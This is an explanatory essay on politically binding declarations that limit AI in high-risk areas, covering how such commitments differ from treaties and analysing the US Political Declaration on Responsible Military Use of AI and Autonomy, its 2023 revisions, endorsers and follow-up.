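# Politically Binding Declarations That Limit the Use of AI in High-Risk Domains

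## What makes a declaration politically binding, and how it can set a limit

A politically binding declaration is a commitment that a government makes in public and that other governments can hold it to politically, although it creates no obligation under international law. It may be a joint declaration, a summit communiqué, a code of conduct or a statement by a single leader. Governments have used this form for artificial intelligence, above all for nuclear command, autonomous weapons, military planning, surveillance and the most capable AI models, where an error could kill people or deprive them of their liberty. Treaties on these subjects are scarce. In *Architecture Without an Architect*, the legal scholar Simon Chesterman (2026) calls international responses to AI "overwhelmingly non-binding". Most international limits on AI are therefore promises that no court will enforce. Their value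 depends on what they rule out and what reasons a government has to keep them.

### How a political commitment differs from a treaty

Whether a declaration is a treaty or only politically binding depends on what the states intended. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law, and courts apply this definition by asking what the states meant to do. *Second report on non-legally binding international agreements* (Forteau, 2025) collects the wordings courts have used. In a dispute between Qatar and Bahrain, the International Court of Justice asked whether the minutes of a meeting "create rights and obligations in international law for the Parties". In a case between Bolivia and Chile, it looked for "an intention of the parties to be legally bound". A text that creates even one international obligation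 is a treaty, however loose the rest of its language is.

States that intend to be legally bound have several procedures to follow. Negotiators usually sign a treaty first, and the state ratifies it later, often after a vote in parliament. In the United States, the procedure set out in the Constitution requires a two-thirds vote in the Senate. Article 102 of the UN Charter also requires the parties to register the treaty with the United Nations, and a party cannot rely on an unregistered treaty before a UN body. A political commitment needs none of these steps and takes effect when the governments announce it.

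The consequences of breach differ too. A state that breaks a treaty commits a wrongful act in international law, so it must stop and repair the harm. The injured state may take countermeasures, which are steps that would otherwise be illegal, such as suspending its own duties towards the offender. It may also sue if both states have accepted a court's jurisdiction. Breaking a political commitment has none of these legal consequences. Other governments can protest, cut off cooperation or drop their own promises, but they were free to do so anyway.

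In security matters, the gap between legally and politically binding commitments is narrower than it might seem. Legal force adds weight to a promise but does not supply an enforcer. Arms control treaties seldom give a court the final decision, and a state that catches another cheating tends to protest and then leave. The United States did this in 2019, when it quit the treaty on intermediate-range missiles after years of accusing Russia of violating it.

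### The Helsinki Final Act

The Helsinki Final Act is the standard example of a text that its drafters deliberately kept out of treaty law. The leaders of 35 states, including the United States and the Soviet Union, signed it on 1 August 1975. It covered European borders, human rights, trade and notice of military exercises. Western governments cared as much about its form as its content because they did not want a document that looked like legal recognition of Soviet territorial gains.

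Several features of the Helsinki Final Act show that it was not meant to be a treaty. "Final Act" is the ordinary name for the record of a conference. The text says what "participating States" "will" do, where a treaty would normally say what "Parties" "shall" do. It has no clause on ratification or entry into force. One of its ten principles separates states' legal obligations from the provisions of the Final Act, and says that states will pay "due regard" to those provisions and implement them. The clearest evidence is in the closing paragraphs, which ask Finland to send the text to the UN Secretary-General for circulation and describe it as "not eligible for registration" under Article 102 of the UN Charter.

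The states still took their signatures seriously. In 1986 the same group of states agreed the Stockholm Document, which required 42 days' notice of large military exercises and allowed on-site inspections. The document called these measures "politically binding", so the phrase comes from diplomats themselves, who applied it to a fairly demanding set of rules.

The status of other famous texts is less clear. In his 1977 article *Twilight existence of nonbinding international agreements*, Oscar Schachter recalls that people drew conflicting inferences about what the wartime leaders had intended at Cairo, Yalta and Potsdam, and suspects that some of the ambiguity was deliberate. The US government's *Guidance on Non-Binding Documents* accepts that a non-binding document may carry "significant moral or political weight", but tells negotiators to avoid ambiguity about its status and to have all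 sides confirm that they understand it in the same way.

### When a statement binds in law after all

A government can also bind itself without signing anything. In 1973 Australia and New Zealand took France to the International Court of Justice over its atmospheric nuclear tests in the South Pacific. France refused to take part in the case. During 1974 the French president, foreign minister and defence minister each indicated publicly that that year's atmospheric tests would be the last. On 20 December 1974, the Court ruled by nine votes to six that these statements had created a legal obligation. It reasoned that a declaration could bind a state if the state made it publicly and intended to be bound, even if no one replied or gave anything in return. Because France now had a duty to stop, the Court found that the dispute no longer existed, and it never ruled on whether the tests had been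 lawful.

The *Nuclear Tests* judgments have a limited reach. The Court called for a restrictive reading of statements by which a state gives up freedom of action. In 1986 a chamber of the Court declined to treat a remark to the press by Mali's president as binding, partly because Mali and its neighbour Burkina Faso could easily have made a formal agreement. France's obligation also covered only what it had declared. When France resumed testing underground in 1995, New Zealand tried to reopen the case and failed, because the earlier judgment concerned tests in the atmosphere. The Court's approach has nevertheless lasted. In 2006 the International Law Commission, the UN body of legal experts that codifies international law, adopted guiding principles on unilateral declarations that can create legal obligations, as Duncan Hollis noted in a paper for the Council of Europe.

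Joint texts can also bind states that did not expect to be bound. The Court found in 1994 that signed minutes bound Qatar and Bahrain, and in 2017 that a "memorandum of understanding" between Somalia and Kenya was a treaty. It reached the opposite conclusion in 1978 about a communiqué by the prime ministers of Greece and Turkey. A text's label is some evidence of whether the states intended to be bound, but it is not conclusive.

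### The International Law Commission's attempt to draw the line

Since 2023 the International Law Commission has been working on "non-legally binding international agreements", with Forteau as its rapporteur. In *First report on non-legally binding international agreements*, Forteau (2024) says the aim is not to turn political commitments into legal ones or to restrict their use. States want guidance on telling the two apart, and many worry that the Commission will go further.

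In 2026 the Commission provisionally adopted five draft conclusions, which Anastasiia Santalova reproduces next to the rapporteur's original proposals in *The 77th Session of the ILC through the Eyes of Research Assistants*. The conclusions define a non-legally binding agreement as a written agreement between states or international organisations which "as such" creates no rights or obligations and has no other binding effect under international law. Whether a text meets this definition depends on what the participants intended. If they did not state their intention expressly, a reader has to weigh all the available evidence together, case by case.

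The Commission's hardest debate was about disclaimers. Forteau had proposed that an express statement that a text is not legally binding would be "sufficient" to show intention, but the Commission settled on "normally sufficient". The Norwegian lawyer Rolf Einar Fife (2026), who chaired the drafting committee, explains in his statement *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements* that other clauses might contradict the disclaimer, such as one that sends disputes to a tribunal. Some members wanted the disclaimer to create a legal presumption, while others feared that this would let governments write binding terms and then deny that they were binding. Mario Oyarzábal (2026), in *Statement on the Second and Third Reports on Non-Legally Binding International Agreements*, opposed any softening because he saw no reason to look for evidence that parties are bound when they have plainly said they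 are not. The dispute makes little difference for a typical AI declaration, since such texts rarely contain anything that resembles a tribunal clause.

The Commission has debated the phrase "politically binding" less openly than the word "agreement". A 1997 proposal for a topic called "Politically (not legally) binding acts" had no immediate effect, according to Forteau, and none of the five drafts uses the phrase. By Forteau's count, nineteen delegations opposed the word "agreement" in 2024, while fifteen accepted it or did not object. The opponents objected mostly because their own officials do not use the word when they want to avoid making a treaty. The Commission kept it for now. Its definition describes these texts only by what they lack, which is enough for a lawyer sorting documents but does not explain what "binding" means in the political sense.

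The work is some way from finished. The list of indicators for texts that do not state their status, probably the most useful part for practitioners, has to wait until 2027. Oyarzábal was "discouraged" by the delay. The International Law Commission (2026) adopted its report for the session on 30 July. States began debating it on 26 October, according to *Report of the International Law Commission* (2026), the meeting record of the Sixth Committee, the General Assembly's legal committee.

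### Why governments choose the form

The political scientist Charles Lipson gave the classic account in a 1991 article, "Why Are Some International Agreements Informal?". Lipson argued that governments choose informality when they need to move quickly, want to avoid ratification, expect to revise the deal later, or would rather not make a formal and visible pledge. Hollis, who drafted guidelines on the subject for the Organization of American States' legal committee, made a similar case in a 2021 talk at the University of Oxford. He said that a choice of forms lets states trade speed, flexibility and credibility against one another.

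Governments can also keep political commitments secret. One of Lipson's cases is the bargain that helped end the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, when the Kennedy administration privately promised to remove American missiles from Turkey but refused to put the promise in a signed exchange. The administration could not have made that promise in a treaty, because a treaty would have had to go before the Senate. Helmut Aust told the Council of Europe's committee of legal advisers that governments still have an interest in keeping some non-binding texts unpublished while they announce others prominently.

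Avoiding ratification weakens democratic oversight. Oyarzábal worries that governments could use non-binding agreements to get around the parliamentary approval that treaties require. For "The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements" (2023), the American law professors Curtis Bradley, Jack Goldsmith and Oona Hathaway assembled more than three thousand such agreements made by US officials. They found that, until recently, neither Congress nor the public had any systematic way to learn about them. A new US law has partly fixed this. Hathaway told the Council of Europe that the executive must now report to Congress non-binding texts that could significantly affect foreign policy or that senior members of the foreign affairs committees request in writing.

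A less cynical explanation is uncertainty. Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, in "Hard and Soft Law in International Governance" (2000), argue that legal commitments are difficult to negotiate and limit states' sovereignty, and that both drawbacks grow when states cannot foresee how an agreement will affect them. A softer commitment lets them start cooperating while they learn. This explanation fits military AI rather well. In 2023, the United States proposed a non-binding Political Declaration on military AI. According to *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), this form gave armed forces flexibility, though campaigners for a treaty saw it as an attempt to undercut them.

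Guzman and Meyer (2010), in *International Soft Law*, defend such commitments as a coherent category and offer several reasons for states to choose them, one of which concerns the penalty for breach. A company that breaks a contract pays damages to the other side, but a state that breaks a treaty loses reputation, which hardly benefits the other side. The penalty is therefore mostly a net loss for the two sides together. If both expect occasional breaches, they may prefer a promise with a smaller penalty, even though it deters less.

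A political commitment is easy to leave for the same reasons it is easy to enter, and other governments know this when they decide how far to rely on it.

### How a promise without legal force could change conduct

Most theories start with reputation as the mechanism. A government that publicly breaks its word will have more trouble getting others to accept its next promise. The effect is strongest where the promise was clear and others can see the breach. It also depends on the government having further deals to make with people who care about the breach. Lipson thought that treaties put more of a state's reputation at risk than informal deals do, because a treaty visibly commits that reputation.

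Reciprocity works even between governments that think badly of each other. Each keeps its promise because the other would otherwise stop keeping its own, so neither needs a court to enforce them. But each side must be able to observe what the other does. A tank exercise is hard to hide, while a change to a command centre's software may leave no outward trace, so reciprocity gives weaker support to promises about AI.

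A declaration may bind a government more strongly once a ministry writes it into a regulation or a military manual, because officials then follow it as part of their job and a later government has to take a deliberate step to undo it. In banking, for example, a committee of central bankers with no legal authority agreed in 1988 that international banks should hold capital worth at least 8 per cent of their risk-weighted assets. More than a hundred countries eventually put a version of that standard into their own rules, partly because banks wanted access to foreign markets whose regulators expected it. Fewer countries may adopt an AI declaration that offers no comparable reward.

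A declaration also gives critics a vocabulary and a text they can cite against the government that signed it. Soviet newspapers printed the Helsinki Final Act in full. In May 1976 the physicist Yuri Orlov and other dissidents founded a group in Moscow to record the state's breaches of it, and Western governments raised the group's reports at the follow-up conferences. The Soviet authorities sent Orlov to a labour camp, so the Final Act did not restrain them in the short run, although many historians credit it with helping to organise the opposition that outlasted them. This mechanism needs citizens, journalists or allies who are able to complain, so it cannot work for a secret deal.

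A political text can also contribute to binding law. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the General Assembly adopted in 1948, had no binding force, but two covenants of 1966 turned its contents into treaty obligations. A non-binding text can also influence how courts interpret an existing treaty, which Guzman and Meyer compare to the way a legislature's committee reports help judges interpret a statute. Santalova reports that members of the Commission also discussed the part such texts play in forming customary law, the unwritten rules that arise from what states do in the belief that law requires it. Several members urged caution about these effects, including Oyarzábal, a former advocate of non-binding texts who had come to realise that they too can have legal consequences.

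Sceptics object to all of these routes on the ground that states promise only what they already do or intend to do. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom made this argument about treaties in 1996. They wrote that high rates of compliance are poor evidence that agreements work, because governments prefer shallow agreements, and that the proper measure is how far a state departs from what it would have done without an agreement. The argument is even stronger for political commitments, because a government can word them to suit its existing policy and give up almost nothing by joining. For example, a state with no plans to let software launch its missiles can promise not to do so without changing its policy.

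Sceptics are right that a long list of endorsing states and a clean record of compliance show very little about whether a declaration limits what states do. Their conclusion that declarations have no effect is less secure. Diplomats spend weeks fighting over single words in these texts, and governments decline to join some of them, which is odd if everyone expects the promise to have no effect. A promise that matches present policy may also restrain a state later, when a new government or a military crisis makes the forbidden course attractive. Testing whether a declaration has an effect requires cases in which a state changed something after the promise, or held back when it had a reason not to, and no other explanation fits equally well.

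### Four kinds of limit

A commitment's legal force is separate from its strictness. Abbott and Snidal distinguish the obligation a text creates, its precision, and the power it gives outsiders to interpret and enforce it. Each can be high while the others are low. A treaty may only invite cooperation, while a political declaration may contain a flat ban.

Suppose several governments want to limit the use of AI in detaining people. They could agree on a prohibition, which rules out a use altogether: "We will not use AI in deciding whom to detain." They could choose a reserved decision, which allows AI to assist with a decision but requires a human to make it: "Only a judge will order a detention, whatever an AI system advises." They could set a condition of use, which allows a use only after a stated requirement is met: "We will use AI to advise on detention only after independent testing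 of its error rates." Or they could settle for a practice standard, a general statement of good conduct that rules out no particular use: "We will use AI responsibly in matters of detention."

Suppose a police force in one of these countries buys software that scores suspects by risk and recommends which of them to hold. The prohibition forbids the police to use the scores for that purpose. The reserved decision allows the software as long as a judge signs the order, but a judge with forty files to clear in an afternoon may sign whatever the software recommends, and the government would still have kept its promise as written. Under the condition of use, the strength of the limit depends on the test, and a government that chooses both the tester and the pass mark has not limited itself much. The practice standard would permit almost any version of the scheme, and a critic would struggle to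 name an act that breaks it, though it can still have some value as a shared vocabulary or a first step.

A narrow definition can weaken a prohibition. If the definition of "AI" excludes simple statistical scoring, the police force can keep using it. Still, the four clauses above generally run from most to least demanding for a government, and negotiators who cannot agree on one can often agree on the next.

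In all four cases, a government can limit either what people do with an AI system or how the system itself behaves. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site that gives its authors' own views, uses impersonation as an example. A limit on use forbids a person to direct a system to mimic somebody else's voice, even though the system can do so. A limit on behaviour requires developers to build the system so that it never claims to be human, even when a user instructs it to.

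A government can often keep a promise not to use AI in a certain way by giving orders to its own soldiers and officials. But a promise that AI systems will not behave in a certain way is mostly about products that private companies design, so the government can keep it only by regulating those companies. Keeping it also depends on engineering. According to the same article, developers of today's language models probably could not prove that their systems will stay within such a limit, so a government may endorse a behavioural limit in good faith and have no way to deliver it.

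## The Political Declaration on military use of AI

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy is a two-page text that the United States wrote and invited other governments to endorse. It applies to everything armed forces do with AI, from payroll to weapons. It lists ten measures that states "should" take and six things that endorsing states "will" do, and none of the measures forbids a use of AI. The United States issued two versions in 2023, and the second is weaker than the first in several places.

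### A launch without partners

Bonnie Jenkins, then the State Department's under secretary for arms control, presented the first version of the declaration on 16 February 2023 in The Hague, at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). She invited "all states" to join, according to Reuters' *US issues declaration on responsible use of AI in the military* (2023). The declaration contained twelve statements of best practice. The State Department described it as "non-legally binding guidelines", according to the trade publication MeriTalk.

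Jenkins told the summit that the United States favoured "responsible speed", meaning that armed forces should adopt AI but pay attention to safety and the law of war. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* quotes an official of the Stop Killer Robots campaign, which wants a treaty on autonomous weapons, calling the text "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years".

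The more immediate problem was that no other government endorsed the United States' declaration for almost nine months. Vice President Kamala Harris then announced in London on 1 November 2023 that 32 states had joined, and the State Department released a revised text that month. *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Steene and Jenks, 2023) explains the purpose of individual words in the revised text better than any other commentary. Shawn Steene, a Pentagon adviser on autonomous weapons policy, helped develop the Declaration. Chris Jenks, a law professor who advises the US Army's senior lawyer, was not involved in developing it. Both say openly that they want to promote the Declaration, so their reading is favourable.

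### What changed between February and November

Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy* reprints all twelve of the February practices. Japan, one of the endorsing governments, has the November text on its Ministry of Foreign Affairs website as *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. The table compares the two versions in the order of the November text.

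| November 2023 | Difference from February 2023 |
|---|---|
| A. Military organisations adopt and implement "these principles" | February asked states to "adopt, publish, and implement" principles, without saying which |
| B. Steps such as legal reviews to keep use lawful | "Effective steps" became "appropriate steps"; a new sentence asks states to consider using AI to protect civilians |
| C. Senior officials oversee high-consequence applications | "All" such applications lost the word "all"; the oversight gained "effectively and appropriately" |
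| D. Steps to minimise unintended bias | "Deliberate" steps became "proactive" steps |
| E. Relevant personnel exercise appropriate care | The words "including appropriate levels of human judgment" disappeared |
| F. Auditable methods, data and documentation | These must now also be transparent, but only to "relevant defense personnel" |
| G. Training for those who use or approve AI | Training must now also reduce automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine too readily |
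| H. Explicit, well-defined uses | No change of substance |
| I. Testing across the whole life cycle | Monitoring of self-learning systems went from a requirement to an example |
| J. Safeguards against failure | The ability to switch a system off went from a requirement to an example; "serious failures" became "failures" |
| No equivalent | Human control over nuclear weapons employment disappeared |
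| Moved to the closing commitments | Continued discussions remain, but without the sentence on exports of military AI |

The twelve practices became ten measures because one was moved and another, on nuclear weapons, was dropped. The dropped practice had asked states to keep humans in control of, and involved in, every action critical to informing or carrying out a decision to use nuclear weapons. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* calls this the one significant innovation in a text that otherwise followed existing American and NATO policy. However, the United States, Britain and France had already made the same commitment together in 2022.

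Michael Depp, then a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, gives the fullest explanation of the deletion in *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024). Depp writes that many of the signatories were reluctant to constrain nuclear weapons because they felt that doing so would legitimise them, but names none of these states. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) repeats the explanation in its 2025 yearbook but cites Depp for it, so there is only one account. The explanation is plausible because Austria, Ireland and Malta all endorsed the November text and belong to the 2017 treaty that bans nuclear weapons. A government that considers nuclear weapons unacceptable in any hands has some reason not to sign a sentence about how they should be launched. There is no public record of whether any of the three objected.

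Depp attributes most of the other changes to haggling over single words, and considers them either improvements or very minor. Some do improve the text. The new reference to automation bias addresses a real weakness in human supervision, and the opening paragraph now requires military AI to comply with international law in general. The corresponding sentence in the February version, the U.S. State Department's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023), mentioned only international humanitarian law, which governs the conduct of war.

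Other changes had the opposite effect, and Depp does not discuss them. In the February version, "appropriate care" by personnel expressly included "appropriate levels of human judgment". That phrase comes from Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, where it is the central requirement. The phrase is vague, but its removal matters because, after the nuclear clause, it was the closest the text came to requiring a person to decide something. Steene and Jenks do not mention the removal either. The provision on deactivation was also weakened, though less. In February, states were to design systems so that people could disengage or deactivate them if they behaved in unintended ways. In the current version, states are to have appropriate safeguards, and deactivation is one example.

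Depp also wrongly says that the revised text dropped the commitments to continue discussions and to promote the practices abroad. Both are among the six closing commitments. The revision did drop the request that states consider how to apply the practices to their exports of military AI. Most countries buy their systems from abroad, and for them this might have been one of the more useful provisions.

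### Conditions and good practice, but no bans

The November text contains two of the four kinds of limit described earlier, the condition of use and the practice standard. It has no prohibition, and it omits the nuclear clause, which was the only reserved decision in the February version.

Measures F to J are the closest to conditions of use, because each describes something a system or its users should have before the system enters service. Developers should document their methods and data so that defence personnel can audit them (F). People who use or approve a system should be trained well enough to understand what it can and cannot do (G). The system should have an explicit purpose and be built for it (H). It should pass testing for safety, security and effectiveness, and if it keeps learning in service, someone should check that its safety features still work (I). It should also have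 safeguards against failure (J). The natural reading of these measures is that an army must keep an untested system out of service, but the text only implies this.

Measures B and C are looser conditions. Under B, states take "appropriate steps, such as legal reviews", to keep their use of AI lawful, which they are already obliged to do under the law of war. A legal review is a fairly definite requirement, but B offers it only as an example. Steene and Jenks mention training and procedures for reporting violations as other steps that might count. Under C, senior officials oversee the development and deployment of systems whose failure or misuse could have grave consequences. This is weaker than requiring a named official to approve a project before it goes ahead.

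The remaining three measures are practice standards. Measure A calls for armed forces to adopt the other principles. D calls for proactive steps to minimise unintended bias but doesn't specify how much bias is too much. E calls for appropriate care, a standard that almost any defence ministry could claim to meet.

If an army buys a commercial image-recognition product made for counting cattle, connects it to a drone and uses it untested at the front to pick out targets, it breaks H and I, and probably G. Paul Dean, a senior official in the State Department's arms control bureau, raised this kind of concern in the U.S. State Department's *Digital Press Briefing with Paul Dean* (2024). He said the United States did not want countries buying AI applications and then using them for something they were not designed to do. But if the army's lawyers review the software, a general oversees the project,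 engineers document and test it, operators take a course, and there is an off switch, the Declaration does not stop the army from using the software to recommend every strike in a campaign or connecting it to a weapon that fires without human approval. The law of war still applies to both uses, as it did before the Declaration.

The declaration's measures are deliberately general. Dean called them "meta rules" that are not specific to any technology or application. Steene and Jenks stress that "military AI capabilities" covers more than autonomous weapons. The term includes decision aids, intelligence analysis, recruitment, accounting and payroll. Rules that apply to both missiles and payroll software have to be general, and a ban suited to missiles would make no sense for payroll. The drafters could have written separate rules for weapons, but they chose broad rules, which made it easier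 for states to join.

### The work done by small words

"Appropriate" or "appropriately" occurs in six of the ten measures: B, C, E, G, I and J. Steene and Jenks defend the wording as a way of matching effort to risk. Testing a scheduling program to the same standard as a targeting system would be wasteful, because a fault in the scheduling program usually wastes a few hours, while a targeting fault can kill people. They apply the same reasoning to safeguards, which should be stringent where the consequences of failure are serious.

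That is a good reason for a flexible standard, but each endorsing state decides for itself what is appropriate and need not publish its reasoning. An outside critic who thinks three weeks of testing was too short has no agreed figure to cite. The word "rigorous" in measure I helps a little, since a state that did almost no testing could hardly claim that its testing was rigorous.

The word "relevant" narrows whom a measure concerns. In E it limits the duty of care to those who work on a given system, which seems harmless. In F it has a larger effect. Depp counts the new transparency requirement as a gain for accountability, and it may be one inside a defence ministry, because auditors cannot do much with documents they do not understand. But Steene and Jenks are clear that F does not entitle anyone outside a state's own defence establishment to understand or audit anything, so parliaments,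 journalists and allied governments gain no new right to do either.

Measure D concerns only "unintended" bias. Steene and Jenks explain the qualifier by noting that an army might build a promotion system that deliberately favours air defence officers or people who speak foreign languages, which is technically a bias. They add that the measure uses "minimize" because nobody could eliminate unintended bias entirely. Both points are fair, although the wording leaves harmful intended bias to other rules, such as the law against discrimination.

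Measure C covers only the "development and deployment" of AI, not its use. Steene and Jenks note the omission but point out that measures B, E and G cover use. C was evidently modelled on the procedure in Directive 3000.09, under which senior officials review an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding, with specified exceptions. Once the weapon is fielded, commanders control it and answer for how they use it. This division of labour is sensible enough, since a deputy secretary in Washington cannot supervise individual strikes.

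It still leaves a gap, because how an army uses a system can change a great deal after senior officials have reviewed it. A tool they approved to suggest ten targets a day may, a year later, be suggesting a thousand a day to operators who have a few seconds for each, and nothing in C would prompt another review. Measure H does not close this gap, because an army could satisfy it at the design stage and broaden the system's purpose later. Dean presented H as a principle that AI should always be "developed and used" for a specific purpose, but its wording is narrower: systems should have well-defined uses, and engineers should build them to fulfil their intended functions.

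Even J, which calls for safeguards, is not a rule about human control. Steene and Jenks's example of a good safeguard is an automatic system that destroys a space rocket when it goes off course, which is safer than manual monitoring because it reacts faster than a person could.

### "Should" and "will"

Every measure from A to J tells states what they "should" do, and the sentence that introduces them is a statement of what the endorsing states "believe". Taken alone, the list would be advice. The six commitments at the end use a different verb. Endorsing states "will":

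- implement the measures when developing, deploying or using military AI;
- make their commitment public and release appropriate information about how they are carrying it out;
- support other appropriate efforts to keep military AI responsible and lawful;
- continue discussions among themselves;
- promote effective implementation, and refine the measures or add to them;
- engage the rest of the international community, without prejudice to talks elsewhere.

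The first commitment uses the verb "will", as the Helsinki Final Act did, to turn the ten measures from advice into a political promise. A government that endorsed the Declaration and then fielded untested systems could not claim that it had only expressed an opinion about what states should do. Steene and Jenks similarly take measure A to show that endorsement involves work inside defence ministries as well as a political gesture.

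Although "will" is firm wording, a state that "will" take "appropriate steps" has committed itself only to do what it considers appropriate. The second commitment is the most useful to outsiders because it is the only one that obliges a government to produce evidence of its actions. But it is also qualified by "appropriate", and it sets no deadline or common format and names no body to receive the information.

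### Who endorsed and who stayed out

After the revised text was released, the number of endorsing states rose quickly, from 32 on 1 November 2023 to 46 by 13 November. The U.S. State Department's release *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (November 2023) names 45 of them besides the United States. About a week later, *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries* (Vergun, 2023) gave the figure as 47. According to DefenseScoop's *US eyes first multinational meeting to implement new ‘responsible AI’ declaration* (2024), the number had reached 51 when a Pentagon official spoke to the press in January 2024. It was 54 in March, and SIPRI, citing the State Department's page, gives 58 for the end of December 2024. There appears to be no later official count. Small differences between reports usually arise because some writers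 count the United States and others don't.

More than half of the endorsing states are European, as Depp points out, but the list also includes Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Morocco, Liberia, Libya and Malawi. Dean said in May 2024 that the endorsers included states from every regional group at the United Nations. The list extends beyond America's treaty allies, though Norway, a NATO member, had not joined by March 2024.

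Of the nine states that possess nuclear weapons, only the United States, Britain and France are on the November 2023 list. China, Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea are missing. Depp confirmed in March 2024 that India, Pakistan and Israel had still not signed.

China is not among the endorsing states, though some lists wrongly include it. The official list of November 2023 omits it, and Wang, reporting for the *South China Morning Post* that month, called China "notably absent". In May 2024, Dean said that the group "does not include China". The error probably arose because China endorsed a different document, the "call to action" that 57 governments agreed to at the summit in The Hague where the United States first presented its Declaration.

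These absences limit what the Declaration can achieve between rivals. Portugal's promise to test its own systems does not reassure an American general worried about an untested Chinese one. The Declaration is therefore more like a professional code among colleagues than an arms control agreement. It can still be useful, because allies fight together and share equipment. Depp makes this point about the Philippines, where the United States hopes to base autonomous systems and might face difficulties if the host government considered them unsafe.

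### One plenary and three working groups

The United States had promised to hold a first meeting of endorsing states in the first quarter of 2024. The plenary took place on 19 and 20 March, with 161 participants from 60 countries, according to Akin's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). Forty-six of the 54 endorsing states attended, and the other 14 countries came as observers.

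The fullest report is Breaking Defense's *US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, & Portugal to co-lead global push*, which draws on interviews with two senior officials. The participants set up three working groups and divided nine of the ten measures among them:

- **Assurance**, under the United States and Bahrain, took defined uses, testing and safeguards (H, I and J).
- **Accountability**, under Canada and Portugal, took appropriate care, auditable documentation and training (E, F and G).
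- **Oversight**, under Austria alone, took legal reviews, senior oversight and unintended bias (B, C and D).

The groups were to work for a year and then report to a second plenary in 2025, at a place still to be decided. Madeline Mortelmans, a Pentagon official who spoke at the meeting, said the aim was to make sure the Declaration was "not just a piece of paper". The agenda drew heavily on American experience. One of the main presentations covered the Pentagon's Responsible AI Toolkit, an online collection of guidance that helps officials turn general principles into tests and procedures. Mortelmans denied that the United States wanted to impose its standards on others, and gave Ukraine as an example of a country with something to teach.

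In October 2024 the endorsing states presented their work at a UN side event. UN Web TV's description of the event mentions expert exchanges, best practices and "capacity-building activities", but no country that had changed its procedures as a result.

There is almost no public record of work on the Declaration after January 2025, when the US administration changed. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), a chapter in SIPRI's latest yearbook, covers 2025's diplomacy on military AI in some detail, but mentions the Declaration only as one of several initiatives that the UN Secretary-General had listed in a report. The chapter records no second plenary and no product from the working groups. Government officials held these meetings behind closed doors, so some work may have continued unreported. But a second plenary of fifty-odd states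 would be hard to keep secret, and there would be little reason to try.

Other signs suggest that the United States, the Declaration's sponsor, has lost interest. In December 2025 it was one of five states to vote against a UN General Assembly resolution on military AI, along with Russia, North Korea, Israel and Burundi. Only Russia and North Korea had opposed the previous year's version. Two months later the United States declined to endorse the outcome of the third REAIM summit. Just after that summit, Michael Horowitz and Kahn wrote in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* that Washington was "stepping back from leadership" in such forums, and described the Declaration's capacity-building work as something "previously done". Horowitz was a Pentagon official when the Declaration was gathering endorsements, so this wording is some evidence that the work has stopped.

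A political declaration can fade without any state renouncing it. This one has no secretariat or budget of its own, and the US State Department convened the endorsing states. They are still committed to what they signed, but they can only keep their promise to continue discussions if someone organizes them.

### Has it changed what any state does?

The Declaration had an effect if a state that lacked these practices in 2023 later adopted them because of it. In the United States, the practices came first. The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012, then adopted five ethical principles for AI in 2020 and a plan for implementing them in June 2022. It updated the directive on 25 January 2023, three weeks before Jenkins spoke in The Hague.

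Steene and Jenks trace several of the measures directly to these documents. Measure C corresponds to the Directive's senior reviews, and measure B to the Pentagon's programme for complying with the law of war. Measure D comes from the Pentagon's ethical principle "Equitable", which calls for "deliberate steps" to minimise unintended bias. The November text replaced "deliberate" with "proactive", the word used in NATO's principles. Depp reads the change as a sign that states want to fix bias before it appears, but "proactive" may simply be the word that NATO governments had already approved.

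The Directive is an order within one department, and officials who ignore it can face consequences. It applies to weapons with some autonomy and requires specific officials to carry out specific reviews. The Declaration covers far more kinds of AI but requires far less for each. An American official who complied with the Directive in January 2023 would not have had to do anything new about autonomous weapons when the Declaration appeared.

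Several other leading endorsers also had guidance on military AI before the Declaration appeared in 2023. France published its policy on AI in defence in 2019, Australia a method for ethical AI in 2020, and Britain its approach in 2022. NATO adopted its principles in 2021. The Declaration cannot have caused any of these, so we would learn very little about its effect by finding that all these governments comply with it.

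There is little evidence about states that started with less. Some have carried out the easier half of the second commitment by making their endorsement public, as Japan did by posting the text on its foreign ministry's website. The harder half is to release information about implementation. American officials discussed the Declaration's progress in detail in 2024, but none named a country that had written a new directive or started testing its systems because of it, though they had good reason to mention one. Dean praised Japan, South Korea and Singapore for their contributions to the plenary, and the officials who spoke to Breaking Defense reported enthusiasm for the toolkit. Armed forces can take years to rewrite their doctrine, and some may have done so since. Even then, it would be difficult to separate the Declaration's influence from that of NATO's principles, the REAIM texts or general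 anxiety about AI.

The obvious criticism of the Declaration is that the United States wrote down what it was already doing and asked friendly states to agree. Depp, who supports the Declaration, says the first version "essentially restated" principles from other US policy documents. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* likewise describes it as a way of making the Pentagon's and NATO's texts international. Depp also concedes that talking only to those who already agree does little to change behaviour. This is the sceptics' argument about shallow agreements, and it applies better here than in most cases. The changes between February and November strengthen the argument, because the United States obtained endorsements for a text that no longer included the one decision originally reserved for humans.

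American officials can reasonably reply that a practice long established in Washington may be new elsewhere. Few armed forces have the Pentagon's decade of experience with rules for autonomous weapons, and many will buy AI systems before they have anybody who knows how to test them. Mortelmans said the purpose was to build "states' ability to meet those standards". A small defence ministry may find ten sensible measures and a contact at the Pentagon more useful than a ban on weapons it was never going to build. The fact that the country recommending a safety practice already follows it also does not count against the practice.

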